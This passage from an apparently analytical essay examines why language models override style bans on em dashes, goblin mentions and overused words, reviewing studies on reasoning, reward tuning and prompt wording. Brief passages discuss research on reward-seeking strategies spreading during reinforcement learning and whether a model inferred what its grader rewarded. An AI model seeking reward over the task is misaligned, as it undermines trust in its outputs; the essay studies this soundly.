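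A second experiment gives better evidence that the model could have obeyed. For four of the conflicts, adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the internal state at layer 12 raised compliance with the system message from 13% to 53% without changing the weights. Compliance reached only 16% with the pattern that best separated the two outcomes in that layer, which suggests that, as with Rana's attention measure, an internal signal can accompany an outcome without controlling it.

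### From forbidden answers to punctuation

The words Rana banned were likely answers, not stylistic habits that preference tuning had made more common, so applying the results to em dashes is an inference. An em dash is much easier to replace than a correct answer, so a ban on it should be easier to obey, and Rana's percentages can't be used to predict results for essays. Rana also tested only one fairly small model.

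A model can register a ban, lower the probability of the forbidden token, and still produce it. This more general finding is more likely to carry over. The earlier example of a comma, an em dash and a full stop assumed that the ban lowers the em dash's logit by the same amount everywhere. If em dashes behave like Rana's words, the ban may instead eliminate the dash at most points in an essay and hardly affect it at a few. A tester could check this by repeating the earlier token-probability test at many openings.

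Low pressure to use a word doesn't guarantee that the model will obey a ban on it, judging by the prompts where the ban made an unlikely word more likely. Naming the word makes it a candidate when it otherwise would hardly have been one. This is perhaps less of a danger for em dashes, which are already candidates in most sentences.

### How small slips add up

Rana's model had one chance to break each ban, but an essay offers dozens. Suppose a ban works well enough to leave the em dash with a 2% chance at each of 40 openings. The chance that the essay contains at least one is

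1 − (1 − 0.02)^40 = 1 − 0.446 ≈ 55%

A user who asked for no em dashes would find at least one in more than half of the essays, even though the model avoided the dash at 98% of the openings. For 95% of essays to contain none, the chance of a dash at each opening would have to fall to about 0.13%.

The calculation assumes the slips are independent. If they cluster, fewer essays contain one. For example, if half the essays have a 4% chance of a dash at each opening and the other half have no chance, the average is still 2%, but only about 40% of essays contain one.

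*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that failures both accumulate and cluster. It tests 14 models on conversations in which users add requirements as they go. In one set of tasks, the requirements cover matters such as tone, audience and scope, and other language models judge the results. The models met 90.6% of these requirements, but each task had an average of 6.8. If failures were independent, a model with that success rate would complete about 51% of such tasks without a miss. The actual figures ranged from 53.0% for the weakest model to 76.5% for the strongest, which suggests that failures cluster in particular answers.

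Each task in the other set has one to three format requirements that a program can check, such as placing a keyword at an exact position. The share of tasks with every requirement met fell from 33.4% with one requirement to 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. The success rate for each requirement stayed between 33% and 40%, so adding requirements did not make each one harder to meet.

Forgetting doesn't seem to be the cause. In conversations of four to ten turns, the models followed requirements from the opening message as often as those from the last one. Xu and colleagues note that another benchmark found a decline over 50 turns, so this may not hold for very long conversations.

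### Does thinking first help?

If a model breaks a ban much as people slip into a habit, it should do so less often when it writes more reasoning before its answer, since people slip less when they have more time to prepare.

*Don't Say It!* gives the clearest support for that prediction. It tested gpt-oss-20b on 194 cards from an Italian edition of Taboo. The model had to describe each target word in at most 30 words, without using the forbidden words or any word with the same root. It followed the rules in 97.4% of its descriptions with reasoning on and 72.2% with reasoning off.

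With the ban in place, the share of descriptions that used a forbidden word outright fell from 16% without reasoning to 1% with it, according to the study's full results. The main text, however, reports that only related forms remained. Without the ban, the shares were 55% and 46%. The measure b from the earlier worked example accounts for this difference. By that measure, the ban's strength rose from about 1.9 without reasoning to 4.4 with it, though the second figure rests on only two violations.

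A technical difference between the two settings weakens this result. The researchers applied a repetition penalty only when reasoning was on, to stop the model from repeating itself as it reasoned at length. This penalty lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. It may have suppressed the forbidden words directly, since they were listed in the prompt and probably came up again in the reasoning. Switching off reasoning may also handicap a model that OpenAI trained to reason. Google's much smaller Gemma 3 4B followed the rules in 91.2% of its descriptions without reasoning.

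The same study asked eight people to describe targets, either aloud on the spot or in writing after some thought. The prepared descriptions followed the rules in 39 of 40 cases and the spontaneous ones in 32 of 39. These rates are close to the model's, but people mostly slipped by using related forms of the forbidden words, and only one spontaneous description contained an actual forbidden word. Speech and writing also differ in ways other than preparation time.

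Xu and colleagues gave models more preparation without changing anything else about them. Turning on reasoning raised the share of format tasks that Qwen3.5 9B completed from 16.0% to 28.0%, and from 22.3% to 37.6% for the 27B version. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B can't switch reasoning off, but it completed 12.7% of the tasks on its lowest effort setting, 16.5% on the middle one and 23.1% on the highest. This steady increase matches the prediction. Reasoning also lengthened the Qwen models' responses from about 700 tokens to more than 5,000.

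The results differ for rules that a single stray character can break. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, ran five sizes of the older Qwen3 model on the 541 prompts of the IFEval benchmark, with thinking on and off. Thinking lowered the overall score by only 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points, but between 10% and 20% of prompts switched from success to failure or the reverse.

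Thinking helped with rules that require keeping track of the whole answer, such as its length or how often a letter appears. It hurt with rules about exact form, including "no commas", the benchmark's closest rule to a ban on em dashes. For forbidden words, the effect varied with model size. Senthil Kumar grouped the rules after seeing the Qwen3 results, which could have exaggerated the contrast, but the effects on these groups then went in the same directions in four Hunyuan models from another company, Tencent.

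One reason an understood instruction can fail is that a longer answer has more chances to break a rule. Thinking made some answers much longer. Across all the Qwen3 answers, it lowered compliance with the exact-form rules by 8.5 points, but among pairs of answers with similar lengths, the loss was only about 2 points. That comparison leaves out many of the answers that thinking changed most, so it doesn't show exactly how much of the loss came from length.

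A model can apparently mention a rule against commas in its working text and then use a comma anyway. For the exact-form rules, the relevance of the working text to the rule hardly predicted success, and failed answers had slightly more relevant working text on average.

These studies disagree less than their headline results suggest. The format tasks in *ComplexIF* involve a lot of counting and positioning, and Senthil Kumar also found that thinking helps with those. Thinking probably helps a model follow an em dash ban if the model uses it to check a draft, but thinking mainly about the essay's content might only make the essay longer. No one has compared how often the same model uses em dashes under a ban with thinking on and off.

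### When thinking brings back the familiar answer

More thinking can also lead a model away from what the user asked for. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim et al., 2025) introduces ReasoningTrap, a test of 84 mathematics problems and 80 puzzles. Each closely resembles a well-known problem but contains a condition that changes the solution. In one, the rabbits from the Fibonacci puzzle are permanently infertile, so their number stays the same instead of growing every month. A reasoning model concluded that the infertility was temporary and worked out the usual sequence. In another case, a puzzle stated that it was not the Tower of Hanoi, and a model treated the statement as a typing error.

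Because a wrong answer could mean that the model missed the condition, Jang and colleagues had another language model read the first 15 paragraphs of each solution and judge whether it reflected the stated conditions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers among the solutions that passed this check, first with thinking off and then with thinking on.

| Model | Altered AIME problems | Altered MATH500 problems | Altered puzzles |
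|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 45 → 33 | 51 → 35 | 74 → 38 |
| Qwen3-235B | 46 → 24 | 55 → 27 | 74 → 38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59 → 50 | 57 → 56 | 70 → 69 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58 → 57 | 42 → 40 | 80 → 66 |

AIME is an American mathematics competition, and MATH500 is a standard set of problems. Thinking made both Qwen3 models much worse on all three sets. Gemini did worse mainly on the AIME problems, and Claude mainly on the puzzles. Qwen3-32B's success rate over all its puzzle attempts also fell, from 68% to 37%, so the effect doesn't come from the check excluding different solutions in the two modes.

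Jang and colleagues also compared each paragraph of a solution with the reasoning for the original problem and for the altered one. In wrong answers, the share of paragraphs closer to the original reasoning grew as the solution went on. Accuracy hardly fell until that share passed about 40%, then dropped sharply.

Limiting Qwen3-32B's thinking to 2,000 tokens raised its score on the altered AIME problems from 33% to 54% but lowered its score on the originals from 75% to 31%. Adding a note that the problem contained no errors and that the model should follow it as written raised the score on the altered problems to between 38% and 45%, with little or no loss on the originals. The gain was modest, but it suggests that some failures came from doubt about what the user meant.

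The test is less varied than its 164 items suggest, because the 80 puzzles cover only ten ideas. *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering* (2026) removed ambiguous and nearly identical items before using the test, keeping 52 mathematics problems and 33 puzzles. The models also date from 2025.

Some of the other comparisons in ReasoningTrap are harder to interpret because they compare a reasoning model with a separately trained chat model, such as DeepSeek R1 with DeepSeek V3. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) shows that such comparisons can mislead. Separate reasoning models scored much worse than chat models on "warm restraint", a measure of conversational manner. But when 11 models were each tested with reasoning on and off, reasoning made none significantly worse and improved three. The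 results in the table avoid this problem because each row compares two modes of one model.

There is also evidence in the other direction. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) includes an altered version of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about choosing between three doors. The player should switch doors in the classic version but not in the altered one, yet several models recommended switching in the altered version too. In the study's comparison of familiar and disguised problems, the models that did not reason step by step performed worst. But the study compared different models, rather than the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning, so differences in training might explain the result equally well.

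### Reasoning after being told not to

A model can keep writing out its reasoning even when told not to. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) turned thinking mode off or to its lowest setting in six models and counted how often their answers contained a visible reasoning step. On mathematics problems with open answers, 99.7% did. Adding an instruction to give the final answer directly, without any reasoning, reduced the share only to 62.0%. The same instruction reduced it from 46% to 5% on multiple-choice questions and from 5% to almost zero on yes-or-no questions.

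Like GPT-4.1's em dashes, this default habit persists despite an explicit ban that is hard to misunderstand. But reasoning steps, unlike em dashes, often help the model answer correctly. In the five models whose thinking mode could be switched off completely, the instruction lowered accuracy on the open problems by about 15 points. Lei and colleagues also wrote the beginning of the reply for four models, so that the answer had to come first. These first answers were correct 33% of the time, compared with 84% when the models could reason before answering.

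Visible reasoning persisted most where leaving it out reduced accuracy most. A competing goal, such as getting the answer right, would explain that pattern at least as well as a habit would. When the researchers rewrote a set of multiple-choice questions for Qwen3-32B, 90% of its answers contained reasoning if it had to produce a value, but only 37% did if it had to confirm or reject a proposed one. If the subject of the question triggered a habit, these rates should have differed less. But the rewriting also changed the wording of the questions, which could itself have triggered the habit.

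### How close these failures come to capture errors

The failures in ReasoningTrap look like the capture errors that Norman described. The altered problem starts out like a familiar one, and then the familiar solution takes over, as when the person at the copying machine counted "jack, queen, king" after "ten". It also fits this description that wrong answers contain a growing share of paragraphs that follow the familiar solution.

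The effect of thinking fits the comparison with human slips less well. People slip when they act quickly or without attention, so more deliberation should protect them, but in the Qwen3 models it made failures more likely. This may be because a model's working text becomes part of its input. Once a few lines follow the familiar solution, they make the next familiar line more likely, so extra thinking would reinforce the old routine. Also, when a model treats "infertile" as an error, it changes the task before carrying it out. In a person, that would be a faulty plan rather than a slip, because the action follows from the person's decision.

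The Taboo results match the effect of preparation in people better, but they are less like a capture error in structure, because the description does not share a practised sequence with another task. The forbidden words are those most closely associated with the target, so the game is more like Rana's experiment than like driving to the office by mistake.

Neither study measures practice, which is what makes the captured routine strong. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It compares models' answers to 30 popular riddles with their answers to versions in which a few words were changed to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because his horse is named Friday. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, and the answer is simply that three days have passed. Nine models answered 84.9% of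 the originals correctly but only 50.7% of the altered riddles. About nine in ten of their errors on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick.

The researchers estimated how well the models had memorised each riddle by showing them its first 40% and asking them to continue it word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. The odds ratios were 1.43 and 0.76 respectively, where 1 would mean no relation. Capture errors should show this pattern, with more practice on the old version leading to more errors on the new one. The evidence is still correlational, because nobody experimentally varied which riddles the models were trained on.

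The 100 people in the study showed the reverse pattern, with 50.5% correct on the originals and 80.5% on the altered versions. Fascendini and colleagues take this as a sign that people reason more flexibly. But the analysis excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, so the remaining participants had little or no practised answer to repeat. A fairer comparison would teach people the original riddles before giving them the altered ones. The models answered without a thinking mode, so the experiment can't show whether reasoning first would have helped them avoid the memorised answer or, as in ReasoningTrap, led them back to it.

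## Tracing a style tendency to its source in training

The riddle study estimated practice indirectly, from how much of each riddle a model could recite. A developer can directly examine the rewards, the training data and saved versions of the model. The repair depends on the tendency's source, because removing a faulty reward won't help with a style the model picked up in pretraining.

### How a small bonus makes a feature common

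In preference tuning with reinforcement learning, a single formula combines the reward with the penalty for drift. For each prompt x, the aim is to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the score for answer y, π_ref is the starting model and π is the new one. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are, and β sets how much that distance costs. The best possible result is

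π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

The sign ∝ means that the probabilities still have to be rescaled to add up to 1 for that prompt. DPO is derived from the same formula.

Suppose answers with a stylistic feature score 0.1 higher than answers without it, and β is 0.05. Training then multiplies the odds of the feature by exp(0.1 / 0.05), which is about 7.4. If 5% of answers had the feature at the start, the odds rise from 0.053 to 0.39, so 28% of answers now have it. If the developer starts a second round from this model with the same bonus, the share reaches 74%.

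The effect of a given bonus depends on β. With a β of 0.5, the same bonus would raise the feature only from 5% to 6%. Training may also stop before it reaches the optimum, so the formula predicts the direction of the change more reliably than its size.

In the formula, each prompt has its own optimum, so a bonus that applies only to prompts asking for a playful tone leaves the answers to all other prompts unchanged. But a real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that makes a word more likely in playful answers can make it more likely elsewhere. The drift penalty counteracts this only on prompts that come up in training. A style can also spread when developers reuse the model's answers as training data for other tasks.

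### Why a ban may have little to set against the bonus

The formula also applies to a prompt that forbids the feature. Suppose the starting model uses the feature in 5% of answers by default and in 0.5% under a ban. If the grader gives the bonus in both cases, training raises the default rate to 28% and the rate under the ban to 3.6%, so a user who bans the feature sees it about seven times as often as before. The strength of the ban, measured by b, is still 2.3, because the reward has multiplied both odds by the same factor. This matches result A in the earlier worked example. A uniform bonus can't by itself produce result B, in which the ban grows weaker.

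If hardly any of a grader's training prompts ban a style, its training provides little evidence that a ban should reverse the usual preference, so the grader might keep giving that style a bonus even when a prompt bans it.

Even a grader that handles bans correctly may have little influence if they are rare. Suppose that one prompt in a thousand forbids the feature, and that breaking the ban costs a full point, ten times the bonus. If the model could only use the feature more everywhere or less everywhere, the average reward for using it would be

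0.999 × 0.1 − 0.001 × 1 ≈ 0.099

The bans would reduce the incentive by about 1%. To cancel it, they would have to appear in about 9% of prompts.

This calculation overstates the problem because real models can learn to behave differently when a prompt contains a ban. But they need examples to learn from, and with a residual rate of 0.5%, a thousand answers to prompts with the ban would include only about five violations for training to penalise. Training on other instructions can partly make up for the lack of examples, which may be how Claude Opus 4.6 came to drop its em dashes completely. It is unclear how often developers' training prompts forbid a stylistic feature, so a shortage of bans is only a possible cause of overridden instructions.

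### OpenAI's goblin investigation

The goblin case is unusual because the developer looked for the cause and published what it found. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation, and OpenAI began checking for specific verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for the check to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

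Mentions of creatures became more common still with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that they were concentrated in responses using ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. These made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so on average they mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did. The Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language and told the model to acknowledge the world's strangeness, which could explain some odd metaphors, but the passages that OpenAI published from it do not mention creatures.

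The company then used its coding tool, Codex, to compare answers to the same training tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, tending to score answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This figure measures how consistent the preference was, but not how strong. Those answers may also have been more playful in other ways that the reward favoured. OpenAI does not report retraining a model without the reward, which would have tested the cause more directly.

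Creature mentions rose in nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, although the formula predicts no change without the prompt if the reward is tied to it. For example, with invented numbers, mentions might rise from 1% to 3% of answers with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.03% without it. Because such mentions are rare, tripling their rate adds about 1.1 to the logit in either case. We would therefore expect the parallel rise if training had increased the logit by a similar amount everywhere, through the shared weights.

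The reward had led the model to mention goblins in its answers, and reusing those answers in supervised fine-tuning created a feedback loop that reinforced the habit without any further reward. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Further investigation also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

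OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned creatures less often. This change removed a prompt but did not retrain the model, so the drop shows how much the prompt had increased the mentions, not that the model had lost the tendency. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out examples containing creature words. It gives no figures for a model trained entirely after those changes. GPT-5.5 came too early to benefit from them and mentioned goblins and gremlins even more often than GPT-5.4.

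That left the instruction in Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes its opening as "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons". The instruction also covers all other animals and creatures, unless they are clearly relevant to the user's request.

The published figures measure how often creatures appeared in ordinary use and in training. They show how far the style spread across contexts, but not whether the model ignored a ban. OpenAI does not say how often GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins in Codex before and after it added the instruction. It did publish a command that starts Codex without the lines about goblins, which would let a user compare the rates with and without them. The nearest thing to an overridden request is an anecdote in The Decoder. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn out of text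 characters and got something closer to a goblin, though it may have been just a badly drawn unicorn.

### Why a rewarded trait spreads

In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research study why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures behind such a change, and they tested it on several training pipelines. They want to use measurement to settle arguments about what training encourages. Such an analysis might show how much of the rise in goblins without the Nerdy prompt came from rewards given with that prompt.

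The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* had reached a similar conclusion with a toy mathematical model. In that model, reward-seeking reasoning can be very rare at the start of training and still dominate by the end if the training is varied enough.

A stylistic feature can also work in many environments. An em dash fits an essay, an email or a product description, so a grader slightly biased toward it could reward it in all three, and the updates would reinforce one another. By the same logic, a feature that suits only a few kinds of answer should be reinforced less by varied training. The original argument is about strategies, so extending it to punctuation would need its own test.

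The goblin mentions look somewhat more like a habit than reward-seeking. If the model mentioned goblins because it had worked out that the Nerdy grader rewarded them, it would have had no reason to mention them when that grader was not scoring its answers. But it might have done so anyway if it could not tell which grader applied, and OpenAI does not report testing what the model believed about its graders.

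The spread also shows that requesting a style during training, as inoculation prompting does, may not confine it to the training prompt. The Nerdy prompt included an instruction to be playful, but the model still mentioned creatures without that prompt. Perhaps a prompt with an explicit instruction to mention goblins would have kept the model from mentioning them without it.

### Comparing models before and after tuning

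Outsiders rarely have access to the rewards used in training, but they can compare a base model with its tuned version when a developer releases both. In the only such comparison of em dash use so far, the tuned model used fewer than the base model, contrary to the usual account that tuning increases their use. Freeburg had both versions of Llama 3.1 8B write on ten essay topics. The base model used four em dashes in 8,186 words, or 0.49 per 1,000, and the tuned model used none in 9,241. The base model also used 28 Markdown features, such as headings and bullet points, while the tuned model used 5.

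If both versions used dashes equally often, all four would appear in the base model's text by chance about 5% of the time. But the tuned Llama models in Freeburg's larger study also used none in about 40,000 words, so tuning probably removed them.

Other features became more common with tuning. In *Do LLMs Write Like Humans?*, summarised in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), Reinhart and colleagues gave models the first 500 words of human texts, had them write the next 500, and measured 66 features of grammar and style. The tuned models used present participial clauses, as in "The team revised the plan, *reducing* its cost", two to five times as often as people did. They also used 1.5 to 2 times as many nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "reduction"). The base versions of Llama came closer to human writing than the tuned versions.

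Reinhart and colleagues trained a program on these features to identify which of six models, or human writers, had produced a text. It was right 66% of the time, compared with about 14% for guessing. So the models did not all acquire the same style, although one might expect them to if style came straight from a web corpus that they largely share. Differences between their corpora could also explain some of the variation.

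In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) studied single words by having the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. The verb "underscore" went from 4.3 uses per million words in the base model to 124.9 in the tuned one, and "nuanced" went from 0.6 to 51.4. The tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of them significantly more often than the human authors did.

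Some of the largest increases are unreliable. A rate of 0.6 per million is about one use in all of the base model's output, so a few odd continuations can produce an enormous percentage increase. The top twenty words include "radar" and "theanine", a compound found in tea. Juzek and Ward accept that evaluators are unlikely to have promoted "radar".

Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, dealt with this by taking a window of 50 words and punctuation marks from each continuation and recording only whether a word appeared in it, so a text that repeats "radar" twenty times counts once. They compared how people, base models and tuned models in six families continued 42,000 abstracts. This method also found overused words, including more ordinary ones such as "suggest", "additionally" and "strategy", and the results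 held up when they changed the settings and tried other data.

Their Triangulated Preference Shift measures how much of the overuse arose after the base stage. Despite its name, it can't separate the effects of preference tuning from those of supervised fine-tuning, because the tuned models had been through both. Juzek and Ward had argued that nobody knew of a link between supervised fine-tuning and overused words, but the goblins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data now suggest one. Researchers could separate the stages with the OLMo models, whose developers also publish versions saved between supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning.

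Some evidence suggests that the wording of the corpus alone does not explain a model's stylistic habits. The earlier *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) identified 21 words that had become much more common in scientific abstracts, probably because scientists were using chatbots. "Delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words between 2020 and 2024. The study found no evidence that training data, model architecture or choice of algorithm caused the overuse. It also measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability. As Ward explains in Florida State University's *Why Does ChatGPT ‘Delve’ So Much?*, abstracts with these words had lower perplexity under the tuned Llama than under the base model. A whole abstract may have lower perplexity for reasons unrelated to a few words in it, so this is weaker evidence than counting how often the models write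 those words.

Nobody has yet made the comparison for the "not X but Y" pattern. Boggia thinks RLHF is probably the decisive cause but says this is an inference from the studies of single words. Boggia also suspects that marketing copy and motivational posts in web corpora contribute, since emphatic corrections correlate with reader engagement there. If that is right, a base model continuing an advertisement should already overuse the pattern.

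### Do evaluators actually prefer these words?

Juzek and Ward also tested the step these comparisons leave out, the evaluators' choices. They had the tuned Llama write hundreds of versions of the same abstracts from keywords. They then chose 30 pairs of versions of about equal length, one with many of the words that became more common with tuning and one with few. They left out versions containing "delve" or other notorious words, because people may have learned to dislike those words.

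Technology companies often hire evaluators in the Global South, so Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people there, mostly in Africa. They excluded nearly half, mainly for failing attention checks, and kept 4,039 ratings. Participants preferred the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time, a small but statistically significant difference.

Reward models usually turn such choices into scores with the formula

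P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

A preference of 52.4% corresponds to a difference in reward of about 0.096, almost exactly the bonus in the example at the start. With a β of 0.05, that difference would multiply the odds of the word-rich version over the other by nearly seven. Training could therefore turn a preference that an evaluator never noticed into an obvious style.

But the two versions in each pair differed in many words at once, so the bonus for any one word would be smaller. "Underscore" became 29 times as common in the tuned Llama. With the same β, that increase would require a bonus of about 0.17 for this word alone, which means evaluators would prefer the version containing it 54% of the time. The experiment found a weaker preference than that, even for whole groups of such words. Meta's evaluators may have had stronger preferences than these participants,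 its training may have penalised drift less, or supervised fine-tuning may have contributed. The experiment makes it plausible that evaluators' preferences started the overuse, but it can't show that they account for all of it.

### Where the em dash might come from

Freeburg offers the markdown hypothesis to explain why models already tended to use em dashes before evaluators reinforced the habit. Markdown syntax doesn't use the em dash, so the tendency would have to carry over from the dashes that markdown does use.

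The Llama result only slightly supports this theory. The base model produced markdown and a few em dashes, but far fewer em dashes than the human essays averaged, so pretraining had not left it with an excess. The theory is also hard to refute, as Freeburg acknowledges. It can explain any rate of em dash use by saying that tuning either amplified or suppressed the tendency.

Freeburg also discusses Sean Goedecke's proposal that models get their em dashes from digitised nineteenth-century books. Training corpora include many of these books, and em dashes were most common in the literature of that period. The markdown and old-book explanations could both be partly true, but they lead to opposite predictions about a base model trained mainly on old books, which should use many em dashes if the habit comes from the books and few if it comes from markdown.

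Evaluators may also think em dashes look educated. Freeburg objects that other marks of educated prose, such as semicolons, do not survive a ban on markdown as em dashes do. But Freeburg did not count semicolons, and an instruction to avoid headings and bullet points forbids neither mark, so semicolons may survive just as well.

The most direct evidence about ChatGPT is a public statement by Altman that Freeburg cites. In one place, Freeburg describes Altman as saying that OpenAI adjusted the frequency of em dashes because of users' preferences, and in another as confirming that OpenAI deliberately raised it. If OpenAI did raise it, markdown and old books might still explain why ChatGPT used em dashes at all, but they aren't needed to explain why it used so many. Freeburg does not report Altman saying which stage of training OpenAI changed.

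A better test would compare the base and tuned versions of a model that uses many em dashes. DeepSeek V3 would be a good model to start with, because DeepSeek released its base version and the tuned version still used some em dashes when explicitly told not to. Freeburg writes that this comparison is impossible for now because OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek have not published their base models, which is true of GPT-4.1 but not of V3.

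## Correcting the style without retraining

Most people who want to remove a stylistic habit can't change the model's weights. They can reword the prompt, and if that doesn't work, they can generate several answers and keep the best one, or ask the model to revise its draft. Someone who runs the model on their own machines can also change how the software turns logits into text. The later options mostly take more computation and engineering, so it makes sense to stop at the first one that works.

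### Wording the instruction

In *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic advises developers to describe the format they want instead of the one they don't want. Its example replaces "Do not use markdown in your response" with a request for flowing paragraphs. Anthropic also recommends including examples of the desired text and writing the prompt in the desired style, because removing markdown from a prompt can reduce the markdown in the answer. By the same logic, removing em dashes from the prompt and its examples may reduce them in the answer.

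OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* gives both kinds of instruction. One sample prompt describes plain prose with familiar words, and another lists things to avoid, including "delve" and "X, not Y". Anthropic doesn't fully follow its own advice, since its sample prompt against bullet points contains "DO NOT" and "NEVER" in capitals. Neither company publishes test results with these recommendations.

One argument for positive wording is that naming a word can make a model more likely to use it, as Rana found for some prompts. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested wording more directly in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, by asking short questions that required answers of an exact length and varying only how they stated the requirement. Eleven models gave the right length 49.5% of the time when told to use exactly a given number of words, 39.0% when told not to use more or fewer than that number,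 and 28.9% when told to avoid any other number.

Negation doesn't explain all of this. "Do not fail to answer using exactly eight words" worked as well as the positive version. In a follow-up with nine models, a positive sentence that left the number until the end scored 36.7%, close to the "avoid" version's 33.8% and far below the original's 54.9%. Stating the requirement early in a short sentence may help as much as stating it positively.

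These sentences all set the same requirement, but a positive version of an em dash ban can easily require less than the ban itself. When Freeburg asked GPT-4.1 for flowing prose without markdown, it kept most of its em dashes, and the explicit ban removed many more. A compromise would be "Join clauses only with commas, semicolons, colons or full stops", which rules out the dash without mentioning it. Nobody seems to have compared this wording with a plain ban. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) suggests that, for code, models follow "use X" more easily than "do not use Y", but does not test this. In the same study, models obeyed more than 99% of constraints that matched their usual way of writing code and did markedly worse on those that conflicted with it, regardless of how the prompt encoded them. Better wording may therefore reduce the conflict but not remove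 it.

Advice about where to put the instruction is inconsistent. In its general guide, OpenAI recommends the beginning of the prompt. Anthropic recommends putting long documents first and the instructions below them, which brings the instructions nearer to the answer. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, the company's own software now places top-level instructions after the input for its newest models.

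Moving an instruction nearer to the output is worth trying, but test results are mixed. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) found that moving a block of 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message, just before the essay task, raised compliance by 6.6 percentage points in Claude Haiku, lowered it by 8.7 in Gemini Flash, and made no clear difference in Claude Sonnet 5. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found that Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models followed the early items in a list of constraints more reliably, while Claude and Gemini models followed the later ones more reliably.

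A plain instruction is enough for a model like Claude Opus 4.6, which stopped using em dashes when Freeburg told it to. If a model still uses some dashes after two or three clear wordings in different positions, further rewording is unlikely to be the best use of time.

### If-then plans

People who want to change a habit often do better with a plan that specifies when to act. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer calls such a plan an implementation intention. It has the form "if situation X arises, I will do Y", such as "if I want a biscuit after lunch, I will make tea". In Gollwitzer's account, making the plan links the cue to the new response, so the cue later triggers that response with little deliberation, much like a habit.

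A prompt can have the same form but doesn't seem to have the same effect. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) added one rule to the instruction files that coding agents read at the start of a session. The rule required a marker comment in every Python function the agent wrote or changed. The table shows how often agents followed it throughout a session, averaged over up to 86 programming tasks.

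| Model | "Add the comment" | The same, with a reason | "If you add or modify a function" | "Never ... without the comment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The conditional version did worse than the direct one in the three models that followed the rule often enough to compare. Tsuchida and colleagues think an agent can more easily overlook a conditional rule because it must first judge whether its action meets the condition. Giving a reason helped gpt-oss-120b but hurt Claude Sonnet 5, although Anthropic recommends giving reasons. The study used only one sentence for each style, so some of the differences may come from the particular sentences.

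The comparison with people is limited in two ways. A person forms the plan in advance, and it changes how they respond to the cue. A prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, so a conditional sentence has to compete with the trained tendency again at every opening. The rule about comments also only weakly resembled Gollwitzer's plans. Every session that counted met its condition, so the "if" didn't identify a particular moment, and the rule added a new action instead of replacing an old one. An instruction such as "if you are about to use a dash, use a comma" would be a fairer test.

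### Choosing a draft or rewriting it

If prompting doesn't remove the habit, a developer can generate several answers and keep the best. Boggia tried this with emphatic corrections of the "not X but Y" kind, generating six candidates for each of six Italian prompts and using a program to keep the one with the fewest corrections. The average fell by about two thirds, from 59.9 to 20.9 per 10,000 words. Boggia's one-line instruction had achieved a similar reduction with a sixth of the computation, though the baselines differ.

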